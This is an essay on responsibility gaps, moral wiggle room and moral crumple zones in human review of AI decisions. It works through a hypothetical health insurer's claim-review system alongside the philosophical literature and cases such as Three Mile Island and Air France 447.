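# Responsibility gaps and moral wiggle room: how human review of AI decisions shifts blame

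## What it means to keep a person in the loop, and three ways blame can go wrong

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check an AI system's output before, or soon after, it affects somebody. Organisations use it to catch errors and to have a person answer for the outcome, and some laws require it for the second reason. A review step might catch many errors and still misplace the blame for the rest.

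In a hypothetical case, a health insurer uses an AI system that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. An employee sees each recommendation with a one-line reason and a link to the patient's full file, and no decision takes effect until she approves or changes it. The system recommends refusing a scan for a patient with chest pain, and she approves the refusal. The refusal is a mistake, and without the scan, the patient's treatable condition becomes a lasting injury.

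That description leaves out nearly everything that matters for blame. Who is to blame, if anyone, depends on whether the file contained a letter from the patient's doctor that exposed the mistake, whether the employee opened it, whether she had ten minutes for the claim or twenty seconds, and whether anybody at the insurer had seen figures on how often the system wrongly refused claims.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

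The employee is a *human in the loop* because she must approve, or can change, each output before it takes effect. She would be *on the loop* if the system sent out refusals by itself while she watched a dashboard and could stop or reverse any that worried her. If the system settled claims with nobody watching, people would be *out of the loop*, although managers and engineers would still have chosen the system and its settings. *Human oversight*, the usual term in law, is broader and covers anyone who monitors an AI system and has the power to intervene.

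If the reviewer does nothing, a refusal waits when she is in the loop but goes out when she is on the loop. These labels are a poor guide to how much influence she has. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) cites a finer scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, with ten levels that run from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. An employee in the loop who has twenty seconds per claim may be closer to the automated end of that scale than a colleague on the loop who has a whole day to look into five odd refusals.

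The arrangement also has an economic problem, which was raised at the start of the debate. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered a human expert who checks each of a machine's diagnoses and assumes responsibility for them. He dismissed the idea in a footnote because if every machine could have such an expert, nobody would need the machine. The hypothetical insurer has bought the machine and kept the person anyway. That saves money only if she spends less time on a claim than she would need to decide it herself, but she would need that time to make her review worthwhile.

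### What makes a person blameworthy

A person is *morally responsible* for something she did if she stands in the right relation to it for others to hold her to account. *Blame* is a response that may follow if she did wrong. This sense of "responsibility" differs from duty, which is what people mean when they say that an insurer has a responsibility to its patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes it from causal responsibility. Someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may not deserve blame if she had no reason to expect one. Likewise, the employee's click caused the refusal, but that fact does little to settle whether the employee deserves blame for it.

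Philosophers usually add two conditions. The first, the *control condition*, is that people can be blamed only for what they could influence. In Matthias's example, a technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody holds the technician responsible. Likewise, if the insurer's software recorded a refusal whichever button the employee pressed, she could not have prevented the injury.

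She might still deserve blame for something, though. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who does something of his own accord, unaware that someone else would have made him do it if he had wavered. The man could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible. In the same way, an employee who approves the refusal without looking at it seems careless even if, unknown to her, a manager would have reinstated it had she overturned it. So it helps to ask whether she is being blamed for her own conduct or for the patient's injury.

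The *epistemic condition* requires that people bear blame only for what they knew or should have known. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, breaks the knowledge in question into four parts, and all of them have a counterpart at the employee's desk:

- She knows what she is doing. The click refuses a real patient's scan; it doesn't just pass the claim to a colleague.
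- She grasps what makes the refusal wrong. Philosophers dispute whether she must also believe *that* it is wrong.
- She could foresee the consequences. The usual standard is reasonable foreseeability, and there is disagreement about whether she must foresee this kind of injury or only that somebody might come to harm.
- She believes that she has an alternative. Some philosophers deny that blame requires this.

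An employee who never opened the file did not know about the doctor's letter, but most philosophers would not excuse her for that reason, because a person can be to blame for not knowing what she should have known. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person without knowledge she will need. Skipping the file is a benighting act, and any blame for the refusal derives from blame for skipping it.

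Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy ask whether the reviewer was aware, when she skipped the file, that skipping it was wrong. If skipping had become a habit she no longer noticed, the blame has to rest on an earlier lapse, and tracing it back may never lead to a moment when she knew she was doing wrong. Critics reply that such a strict standard would let people avoid blame simply by not thinking about what they do. This reply seems strong for routine approvals, where the danger is that reviewers approve decisions without thinking.

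*Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask, whether or not one is to blame. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can pose questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. A regulator might ask the insurer's medical director to explain the refusal, for example, even if the director had done nothing wrong. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It can also exist without moral fault: the insurer might owe the patient money even if everyone involved had behaved well. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the philosophical debate, keeps them apart, which is better here because paying the patient doesn't establish who did wrong.

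*Automation bias*, a term from psychology, is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also use the term for too little trust in machines. The entry recounts how the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis defensive system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 passengers, after its crew mistook the plane for a military aircraft. Two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly but did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because their captains thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information they lacked.

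Automation bias makes the employee's case harder to judge. She had the letter on her screen and a working button, so she formally meets both conditions. But if most people in her position would also have approved, the insurer could have predicted the error when it designed the job, and some of the blame plausibly belongs to whoever designed it.

### Three failures

Suppose the file held no letter, the employee read all of it carefully, and the recommendation rested on a pattern across thousands of records that no reader could have spotted. The developers had also tested the system as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask. A case like this, where the injury still seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it, is called a *responsibility gap*.

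A harm for which nobody is responsible does not always leave a responsibility gap. Da Silva gives the example of a storm that destroys a house, which leaves no gap because everyone accepts that there is nobody to hold responsible. A test that Da Silva takes from Himmelreich helps to show why the refusal is different: a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people can fairly bear and the amount that the case seems to demand, so there may be a gap even when some people are partly responsible.

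The case is different if the letter lay at the top of the file, the employee had ten minutes, and she approved the recommendation without opening the letter because approving is quicker. The same is true if the managers had a report on such wrongful refusals and left the settings alone because refusals save money. In either case, somebody deserves blame. If the employee says that the system recommended the refusal, the insurer says that a trained employee reviewed it, and people accept both answers, then *somebody escapes blame they deserve*. A proper investigation would find a culprit, though to the patient this may look exactly like a responsibility gap, where there is an injury but nobody is to blame.

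Economists use the term *moral wiggle room* for features of a situation that make such escapes easy by letting people act selfishly while still appearing decent, to themselves or to others. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) collects the forms that researchers have built into experiments, including the chance to avoid information about how a choice affects someone else, and uncertainty about whether a person or some other entity made the decision. It also mentions innocent-sounding reasons such as a shortage of time. The insurance employee has all three, because she can leave the file unopened, she shares the decision with a machine, and other claims are waiting.

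In another version, the employee had twenty seconds per claim, the letter was in a database she could not open, and her manager had warned her about changing too many recommendations. After the injury, the insurer dismisses her and announces that a staff member made an error. She now bears *blame for what she could not control*. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because she protects the technological system by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

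Elish's cases are real accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there shut off pumps that would have helped to cool the reactor. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A clogged pipe that contributed to the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and management had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on "human error". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects to an explanation that looks no further than the operators.

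### How one arrangement produces all three

We blame a particular person for a particular thing, so a single refusal can call for several verdicts. For example, the employee may have had only her twenty seconds, the manager who set that pace may have read the report on wrongful refusals, and the developers may have been unable to foresee part of what the system did. In that case, the employee takes the blame for an error she had no real chance to catch. The manager escapes blame, partly because the employee is taking it. Elish argues that holding operators responsible can hide other people who had equal or greater control. There may be nobody to blame for the part of the harm that the developers could not have foreseen.

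Computing makes it hard to assign blame in such cases even when no learning machine is involved. Philosophers speak of the "problem of many hands" when so many people contributed to an outcome that it is hard to tell who was responsible for what. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner analysed the case and found it hard to place the blame on a single person. But difficulty in *finding* the blameworthy people does not show that there were none, so an insurer that mistakes the problem of many hands for a responsibility gap excuses everyone who was to blame.

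Fixing one failure can make another worse. If the insurer makes a named employee sign every refusal, someone is responsible on paper, but an employee without enough time to review the cases becomes easier to scapegoat. Accepting lack of control as an excuse would protect that employee, but a colleague who never looked at the case could use the same excuse.

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from Matthias's 2004 paper, which argued that nobody has enough control over learning machines to deserve blame for some of what those machines do. Moral wiggle room comes from Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), which used a dictator game, an experiment in which one player alone decides how to split money with another. Players were less generous when they could leave the link between their choices and the results uncertain. Matthias's claim is about who deserves blame,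 and it could hold even if everyone involved were honest and eager to take responsibility. The experiments show a habit of self-excuse, which can thrive even when someone is clearly to blame. Evidence of that habit is therefore not evidence of a responsibility gap, though a widespread belief in such gaps would give people a convenient excuse.

The kinds of evidence also differ in what they can show. Argument can establish what blame requires and whether a described case meets those requirements, but not how often such cases occur. Games with real money show what people do when selfishness earns them more, though in a much simpler setting than an insurer's office. In vignette studies, people read a short invented case and rate who is responsible. This measures how observers assign blame, not whether they are right. Records of deployed systems can show how long reviewers had, how often they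 changed an output and who was harmed by the errors, but seldom what a reviewer was thinking. Legal texts specify who must review and who must pay, but an insurer can comply with them on paper while its employee spends only twenty seconds on each claim.

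## Do learning machines leave nobody responsible?

Matthias's argument starts from how we already assign blame for ordinary machines, which is to whoever had control over what happened. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for what happens, because she could read there what the machine would do. If the machine does something the manual doesn't cover, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Matthias thinks the same is true even of a candle. Someone who burns down his house with one is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

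A learning machine upsets this arrangement because part of its behaviour comes from experience that it gathers in use. One of Matthias's examples is an elevator system in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, and that a system which learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument behind this reply has four steps:

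1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and having alternatives.
2. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can predict or control some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot bear the blame itself.
4. So for some of what learning machines do, it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias takes the third step for granted and spends most of his paper on the second. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so she can only run test cases and check the output. If the network keeps learning in use, her tests go out of date. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the reply that a manufacturer at least knows how often its machines go wrong. He argues that knowing that 97% of elevators run close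 to their best performance does not rule out a particular error. This is probably the weakest point in the paper, because we often blame people for running a risk even though they could not have said in advance who would get hurt.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap also needs the premise that the harm warrants blame, which he does not state. His four steps show at most that nobody is to blame. That is also true when the technician in his example loses a vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, and in that case Matthias is content for society to bear the loss. Several critics reject the unstated premise but accept the rest of the argument.

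### Weapons and the wish to punish

The missing premise is easier to accept when the machine kills people. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, considering each candidate for blame in turn. The programmer could not predict what the weapon would choose. The commander sent it out but did not pick the target. The machine picked the target, but punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody be responsible for the deaths. Matthias had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from much the same reasoning. He thought we cannot do without learning machines and will have to change our moral practice and our laws.

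Sparrow argued that responsibility is missing because a human who did what the machine did would immediately face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject this comparison in *Artificial agents*, for reasons given below.

In 2016, the legal scholar John Danaher described a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites his worry that this frustrated wish may lead people to look for a scapegoat. If so, a real responsibility gap could lead people to blame someone for what she could not control.

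### Four gaps, and why closing one leaves others open

Matthias and Sparrow ask whom we can blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that AI can open a gap in any of them:

- A *culpability gap* is the kind that Matthias described. In their example, an automated car crashes after its driver, the carmaker, several software suppliers and the agencies that regulate traffic have all contributed something, and none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash.
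- A *moral accountability gap* opens when people cannot explain their decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient what the diagnosis rests on.
- A *public accountability gap* opens when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to say why it had gone wrong.
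- An *active responsibility gap* concerns duties to prevent harm before it happens. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her job.

Only the culpability gap leaves a harm with nobody to blame. The other three matter here because a remedy for one of them can look like a remedy for all four.

Suppose the insurer's developers add a feature that gives the real reasons for each recommendation. The employee can now explain a refusal to the patient, so the moral accountability gap narrows. But there may still be nobody to blame, because being able to explain a refusal afterwards does not mean anyone could have foreseen it. Blame does not always require an explanation, either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a well-trained commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon can be culpable for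 the civilians it kills, even if nobody can reconstruct why it targeted them.

Legal remedies have a similar limit. If a law made the insurer pay for every wrongful refusal, the patient would still not learn who did wrong, and a rich company might treat the payments as a cost of doing business. The law would also not cover careless work that happened to hurt nobody. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy, "meaningful human control", involves designing the organisation along with the machine.

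### Tracing blame back to an earlier choice

The most common objection to Matthias concerns his premise about prediction. Somebody chose to install the system, and we can trace the blame back to that choice even if nobody could foresee this refusal. We likewise blame a drunk driver for a crash, even if he had no real control over the car at that moment, because he had control when he decided to drink.

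The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds one of the strongest versions of this idea. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) illustrates his view with a hospital whose managers let a machine decide how to divide money between treatments. For Di Nucci, the managers are as responsible for the result as if they had divided the money themselves.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, suspect that this argument is too strong. They imagine a government choosing between human officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. If choosing the AI system always made the government fully responsible for every later decision, responsibility gaps would be impossible, and they find it puzzling that so many people believe in them. They make the point in passing and stay neutral on whether gaps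 exist. The objection is weak as it stands, because a widely held belief can be false.

A better version of the argument is that if tracing finds someone to blame however careful everyone was, blame no longer depends on anyone having done wrong. The drunk driver is to blame because drinking before driving is reckless. A hospital is not comparably reckless if it installs a diagnostic system after testing it for two years and finding that it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors. Danaher makes a related point against Di Nucci, that a decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless even when the decision that follows is not. If two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field, they are responsible for asking, but it would be odd to hold them responsible for where the arbitrator draws the line.

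So tracing works when the earlier choice was at fault, and whether it was depends a good deal on the point about error rates in Matthias's footnote. If blame requires foreseeing a particular injury, deploying a learning machine will often be blameless. But if blame requires only foreseeing that somebody will probably be harmed, an insurer that knows its system wrongly refuses one claim in fifty meets that requirement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take the second view, saying that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do, should have known better. This seems right, since we treat other risks the same way, but it leaves open whether the risk was worth running.

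Simpson and Müller argue that some risks are acceptable. When a bridge collapses even though everybody took reasonable precautions, we accept that nobody is to blame. They would accept the same for AI if the risk is as low as is technologically feasible and no individual bears an unfair share of it. They therefore agree with Matthias that nobody may be to blame, but deny that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this would probably leave engineers to decide what counts as "feasible". Engineers might honestly believe they had done all anyone could expect, and the rest of us might reasonably disagree. Courts faced the same difficulty with medical negligence and have moved away from relying on doctors' opinions alone.

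### Many hands and group blame

Another reply to Matthias is that the problem is old. In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that responsibility gaps from AI are versions of one of two familiar problems, depending on how one thinks of AI agency. One is the problem of many hands, which the Therac-25 case illustrates. The other is whether a group can be responsible as a group.

The comparison with many hands is partly fair. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before learning machines existed. But they think AI makes the problem worse, because opaque systems make it harder for any individual to foresee or control what happens. An investigator with a complete list of who did what at the insurer might find that several people made small mistakes, and that none of them could have known what the mistakes would add up to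 once the system had learned from them.

Blaming the group would avoid this problem. A company decides through procedures such as votes, which can produce a result that no member directly supports. The philosopher David Copp considers a case in which every member has an excuse but somebody surely deserves blame, and he concludes that the group itself must be an agent we can blame. Christian List extends the idea to machines by suggesting that we treat some AI systems like group agents, with a certain form of moral and legal responsibility of their own. This amounts to rejecting Matthias's premise that the machine cannot bear blame.

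Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that wanting someone to blame does not make anyone blameworthy. A company that responds only to its own interests and not to moral reasons is no more fit for blame than a small child. Even if the insurer is fit for blame, blaming it could shield the manager who allowed twenty seconds per claim. He may have deserved blame personally, and he may be comfortable with a statement in which "the company" accepts responsibility.

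### Too many responsible people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, claims that harm caused by AI typically leaves too many people responsible, rather than nobody. He reaches this conclusion by treating responsibility as owing an answer rather than deserving blame. On his view, a person owes an answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong.

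Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, without being careless. Few people would blame him, but most would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the parents are entitled to ask the driver what happened and whether he took care, and he ought to tell them. A short answer, or sometimes an apology, may be enough. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

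Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system and asks who meets his two conditions. For a fatal accident involving a self-driving vehicle, he considers the software engineers, the quality testers, the compliance officers, the people who designed the alerts and the person in the vehicle, all of whom had some part in the vehicle's development or use. In his view, the difficulty is how to deal with so many responsible people in practice.

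One objection is that this doesn't fill the gap that Matthias described. Kiener says that a person who owes an answer can still escape blame by showing that she took due care, so a dozen people might owe the patient an explanation while nobody deserves blame for her injury. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, he has an answer to the moral accountability gap but not to the culpability gap. His conditions are also harder to apply than the lorry case suggests. The driver plainly caused the death, but it is much less clear that a tester caused an accident by running routine tests that the system passed.

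Still, the distinction helps when thinking about reviewers. An employee who approved a refusal may owe the patient an honest account of what she saw and how long she had to decide, even if she could not have caught the mistake. Asking for that account need not mean blaming her, and her answer may well suggest that someone else is to blame.

### Is the idea of a gap incoherent?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there cannot be responsibility gaps. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine or an organisation did, but no human being can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do something if it is possible. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

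The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the principle that a reason to do something implies that one can do it. Danaher's discussion of moral dilemmas gives some grounds for doubting this principle. He describes a doctor who has time to save only one of two patients. According to a similar principle, that "ought" implies "can", she had no duty to save both. Yet she may feel for years that she failed the patient who died, and Danaher, following Williams, takes this feeling seriously as a sign that the obligation remained. If an obligation can remain when it is impossible to meet, perhaps a reason for blame can remain when it is impossible to blame anyone. One could also avoid the contradiction by claiming only that the harm *seems* to call for blame, but one would then have to explain why the appearance matters.

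Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also suggest why so many people believe in gaps, and their explanation is more persuasive than the proof. They suggest that some people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "somebody deserves blame", when it was really an accident. Others stop looking for someone to blame too early. They see that each worker who ran a faulty machine has an excuse, but overlook the safety officers who never put the safeguards in place. The safety officers are indirectly to blame, even if they were miles away when the machine failed.

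They also object to Sparrow's comparison. If a machine cannot respond to moral reasons, they say, we should compare it with a young child, not an adult soldier, and we do not think anything is missing when nobody blames a child. The objection would also count against Himmelreich's test, which asks whether a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. But the comparison can instead be read as a point about what people lose when a machine replaces a human. When an official refuses a claim, the patient has someone to confront, and she may lose that when a machine takes over the official's job. That would be a loss to her whether or not the machine resembles an adult.

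They propose that we worry about *control gaps* instead. A machine has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, judged by whether it exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap, but a careful driver who crashes because the sun was in her eyes does not. Designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close such gaps, and unlike blame, a control gap can be found before anyone gets hurt. An auditor could judge whether the insurer's rate of wrongful refusals is acceptable without deciding whose fault the refusals are, though that probably wouldn't satisfy a patient who has already been refused her scan.

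### Gaps worth having

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though nearly everyone else in this debate assumes they would be bad. He means gaps in *tragic choices*, where two obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People who make such choices can feel guilty for years, and others may blame them whatever they do. Handing the choice to another person only moves this burden, while a machine, as far as anyone can tell, does not suffer from making it. But we get this benefit only if we don't then look for a human to blame.

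Danaher adds that the machine must be reliable and take account of the competing considerations, and that people should not hand over so many choices that they lose the ability to make them. His argument applies to tragic choices, which may include dividing a limited number of scans among patients who all need one. It does not excuse mistakes, such as refusing a scan because the system misread the file.

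Mainz and colleagues argue, without relying on dilemmas, that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the person responsible, apart from any guilt or punishment. They ask us to imagine two young women, Anna and Dora, in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and nobody will ever find out who attacked whom. Anna's parents would still hope that she was not the attacker. If that hope makes sense, then being a wrongdoer makes a life go worse even when it has no further consequences.

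Suppose that human officials and an AI system would make the same number and kinds of mistakes in deciding who receives financial aid. The applicants fare equally badly either way, but if the officials decide, some people will also have done wrong. That gives us *some* reason to prefer the machine. Mainz and colleagues add that other reasons may outweigh this one, and that we may still want to avoid responsibility gaps in most real cases.

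The obvious objection is that officials also lose the chance to do right. They reply that avoiding a wrong can matter more than doing an equal amount of good. They would rather make two correct hiring decisions than make three and reject a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice, even if both records scored the same overall. This may be so, but the argument assumes that the number of errors is the same whether or not officials can be blamed. If people who expect blame take more care, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believe, then removing the blame could change the number of victims, whose interests would surely count for more than the officials' moral record.

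### Assigning responsibility by control and benefit

If a gap is real and unwelcome, we might fill it by deciding who should bear responsibility. In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, Gong (2025) proposes that responsibility should go mainly to people who freely and intentionally exercised the "prerequisite control" that led to the uncontrolled situation, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. He claims that, in theory, every gap involves at least one such person.

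At the insurer, the managers who installed the system to save money are responsible under this rule. The employee is largely spared, since she did not choose the system and gains little from it beyond her wage. That seems fairer than blaming whoever clicked last. However, there probably isn't someone who fits the rule in every case. A civil servant might introduce an AI system for welfare claims without expecting to gain anything herself. And even if the insurer's managers tested their system as well as anyone could, they would still be responsible under the rule, although they did nothing wrong. The profit they took may be a good reason to make them pay, but it is a less convincing reason to blame them.

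### Using a gap that may not exist

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people cannot escape blame by setting up a learning machine to do something wrong for them. In their view, people who do this to avoid blame are indirectly to blame for setting up the machine.

This is right about what such people deserve, but it does not show that anyone will blame them. Mainz and colleagues distinguish between being responsible, being fit to be held responsible, and in fact being held responsible. A manager may remain responsible and fully deserve blame, but still keep his job if he persuades an investigator that nobody could have predicted the refusal and so nobody is responsible for it.

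Rubel and colleagues, whose work Danaher discusses, call this *agency laundering*. Their example is Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility for what had already happened, citing the system's complexity. Rubel and colleagues found this defense too convenient, because Facebook controlled how it used the system and made money from the advertisements. By Gong's two conditions, Facebook would be a clear candidate for responsibility.

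The argument that there is no loophole also applies most clearly to people who plan to escape blame, and many will not have planned anything. A manager might buy a system because it is fast, and only after an injury start saying that "nobody could have predicted this" because it is useful, and he may even believe it. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he knew or should have known beforehand, which is often possible to check. If he had error reports, patient complaints or a warning from the developer, Matthias's excuse does not apply to him, however opaque the system is. Danaher accepts that people could misuse his own argument by calling an ordinary decision tragic, and he wants organisations to justify that label publicly before they delegate a choice.

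Believing in a responsibility gap can also harm the reviewer. An organisation that fears having nobody to blame can appoint somebody to take the blame, and some philosophers think a person can take on responsibility by declaring that she does. Mainz and colleagues describe putting a human in the loop as a common way to avoid gaps, but say it works only "given suitable background conditions". A reviewer who has only twenty seconds per claim is unlikely to be working under such conditions.

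## What a reviewer's responsibility depends on

When an insurer appoints a reviewer, whether she is responsible for what she approves depends on the conditions she works under. There are several accounts of which conditions matter.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They ask what a person would need in order to do that, and arrive at four conditions:

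- *Causal power.* She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does a workplace that ignores her changes by default.
- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and to know what she could do about it. She need not know everything.
- *Self-control.* She can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep her mind on it.
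- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system, and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly, fails only this condition.

Sterz and colleagues claim that the first three conditions together make a reviewer morally responsible. A reviewer is therefore effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. The racist is fully responsible for what he does, but having him as a safeguard is worse than having none. A well-meaning employee who has no time to read anything is neither responsible nor effective.

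If this is right, an employer can make a reviewer responsible only by giving her what she needs to catch errors: a working override, enough information and a bearable job.

Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access, the second condition, as *having* sufficient knowledge. Read literally, this excuses the employee who had time to open the doctor's letter but didn't, so the condition should also cover what she could reasonably have found out.

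The conditions also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. An investigator can therefore use their account to work out what to look for, but not to settle a borderline case.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018. It sets out two conditions for *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate about weapons, over an autonomous system. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires that we can trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

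Suppose the insurer's system has learned from old records to refuse whatever is expensive. It fails the tracking condition because it responds to the price of a scan rather than the patient's need for one. A good reviewer can correct some of the bad decisions, but the system will keep making them.

Tracing requires someone to meet its condition, but that person need not be the reviewer. The insurer might satisfy it through a medical director who knows the system well, while the employee who approves the refusals meets hardly any of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set.

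In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) uses this account to argue that someone is still to blame when AI causes harm. Khomkhunsorn borrows Himmelreich and Köhler's distinction between strong control, which is full and direct, and weak control, which is partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn thinks that weak control is enough for responsibility and that people who use AI where lives are at stake can foresee the risks.

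That is plausible for the managers who chose the system. But an employee with a working override button and no time to review the decisions also has weak control, so such a low standard would make it easy to blame her. Even if weak control is enough for *some* responsibility, we still need to compare how much control each person had.

Khomkhunsorn worries more that people won't feel responsible, and cites Cummings's idea of a "moral buffer", the psychological distance that machines create between people and their actions. A reviewer who thinks "the system decided" may fail the tracing condition because she doesn't see her own part in the outcome, but it would be odd if that excused her. Tracing seems better suited to judging how an organisation arranges its work than to deciding whether a particular person deserves blame.

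### Seventy-two seconds a file

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions can fail. The employee has to review 400 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. The system is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, or 20 a day. She catches a quarter of these errors, so 15 wrong decisions still go out each day with her signature.

She has causal power because the override works, and her intentions are good. But in 72 seconds she can read only the one-line reason and perhaps a page of the file, so she lacks epistemic access to most of the errors. By the 300th file, her self-control is doubtful as well. On Sterz and colleagues' account, she is not responsible for most of the 15, though she may still be responsible for one where the doctor's letter was on the first page.

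The insurer could reply that nothing stopped her from spending ten minutes on the file of the patient who was later injured. That is true of every file, but ten minutes is the allowance for more than eight files, so although she could have caught any one of the errors, she didn't have time to catch them all. An investigator who starts from the injury looks only at that patient's file, so the error seems easy to catch.

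She would not have done better by reading more carefully, either. Even if ten minutes were always enough to find an error, she could read only 48 files a day. If she couldn't tell which files needed attention, those 48 would contain 2.4 errors on average, whereas she finds five by skimming all 400.

Giving every file ten minutes would take more than eight reviewers. The employee can't hire them, but the manager who set the quota perhaps could, or he could send her fewer files. He can also order an audit to find out how often the system is wrong, and he has weeks to think about it. So he meets the first three conditions for this risk. Sterz and colleagues explicitly allow that an organisation using a system can share responsibility with the person who oversees it. If the employee knew she couldn't review the files properly at that pace and could safely have said so, she may deserve some blame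 for keeping quiet, though much less than she would for causing the injury.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how someone can have the controls and the information and still get too much of the blame. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work, so control passed to two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

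One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane began to stall. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down. But the nose had risen so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

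French investigators blamed a combination of causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the training and the crew's responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish also points out that under American certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so the failure is treated as the pilot's. The insurer's review step could pass an audit in much the same way. Because the employee had the file and a button to press, any remaining error would be treated as hers.

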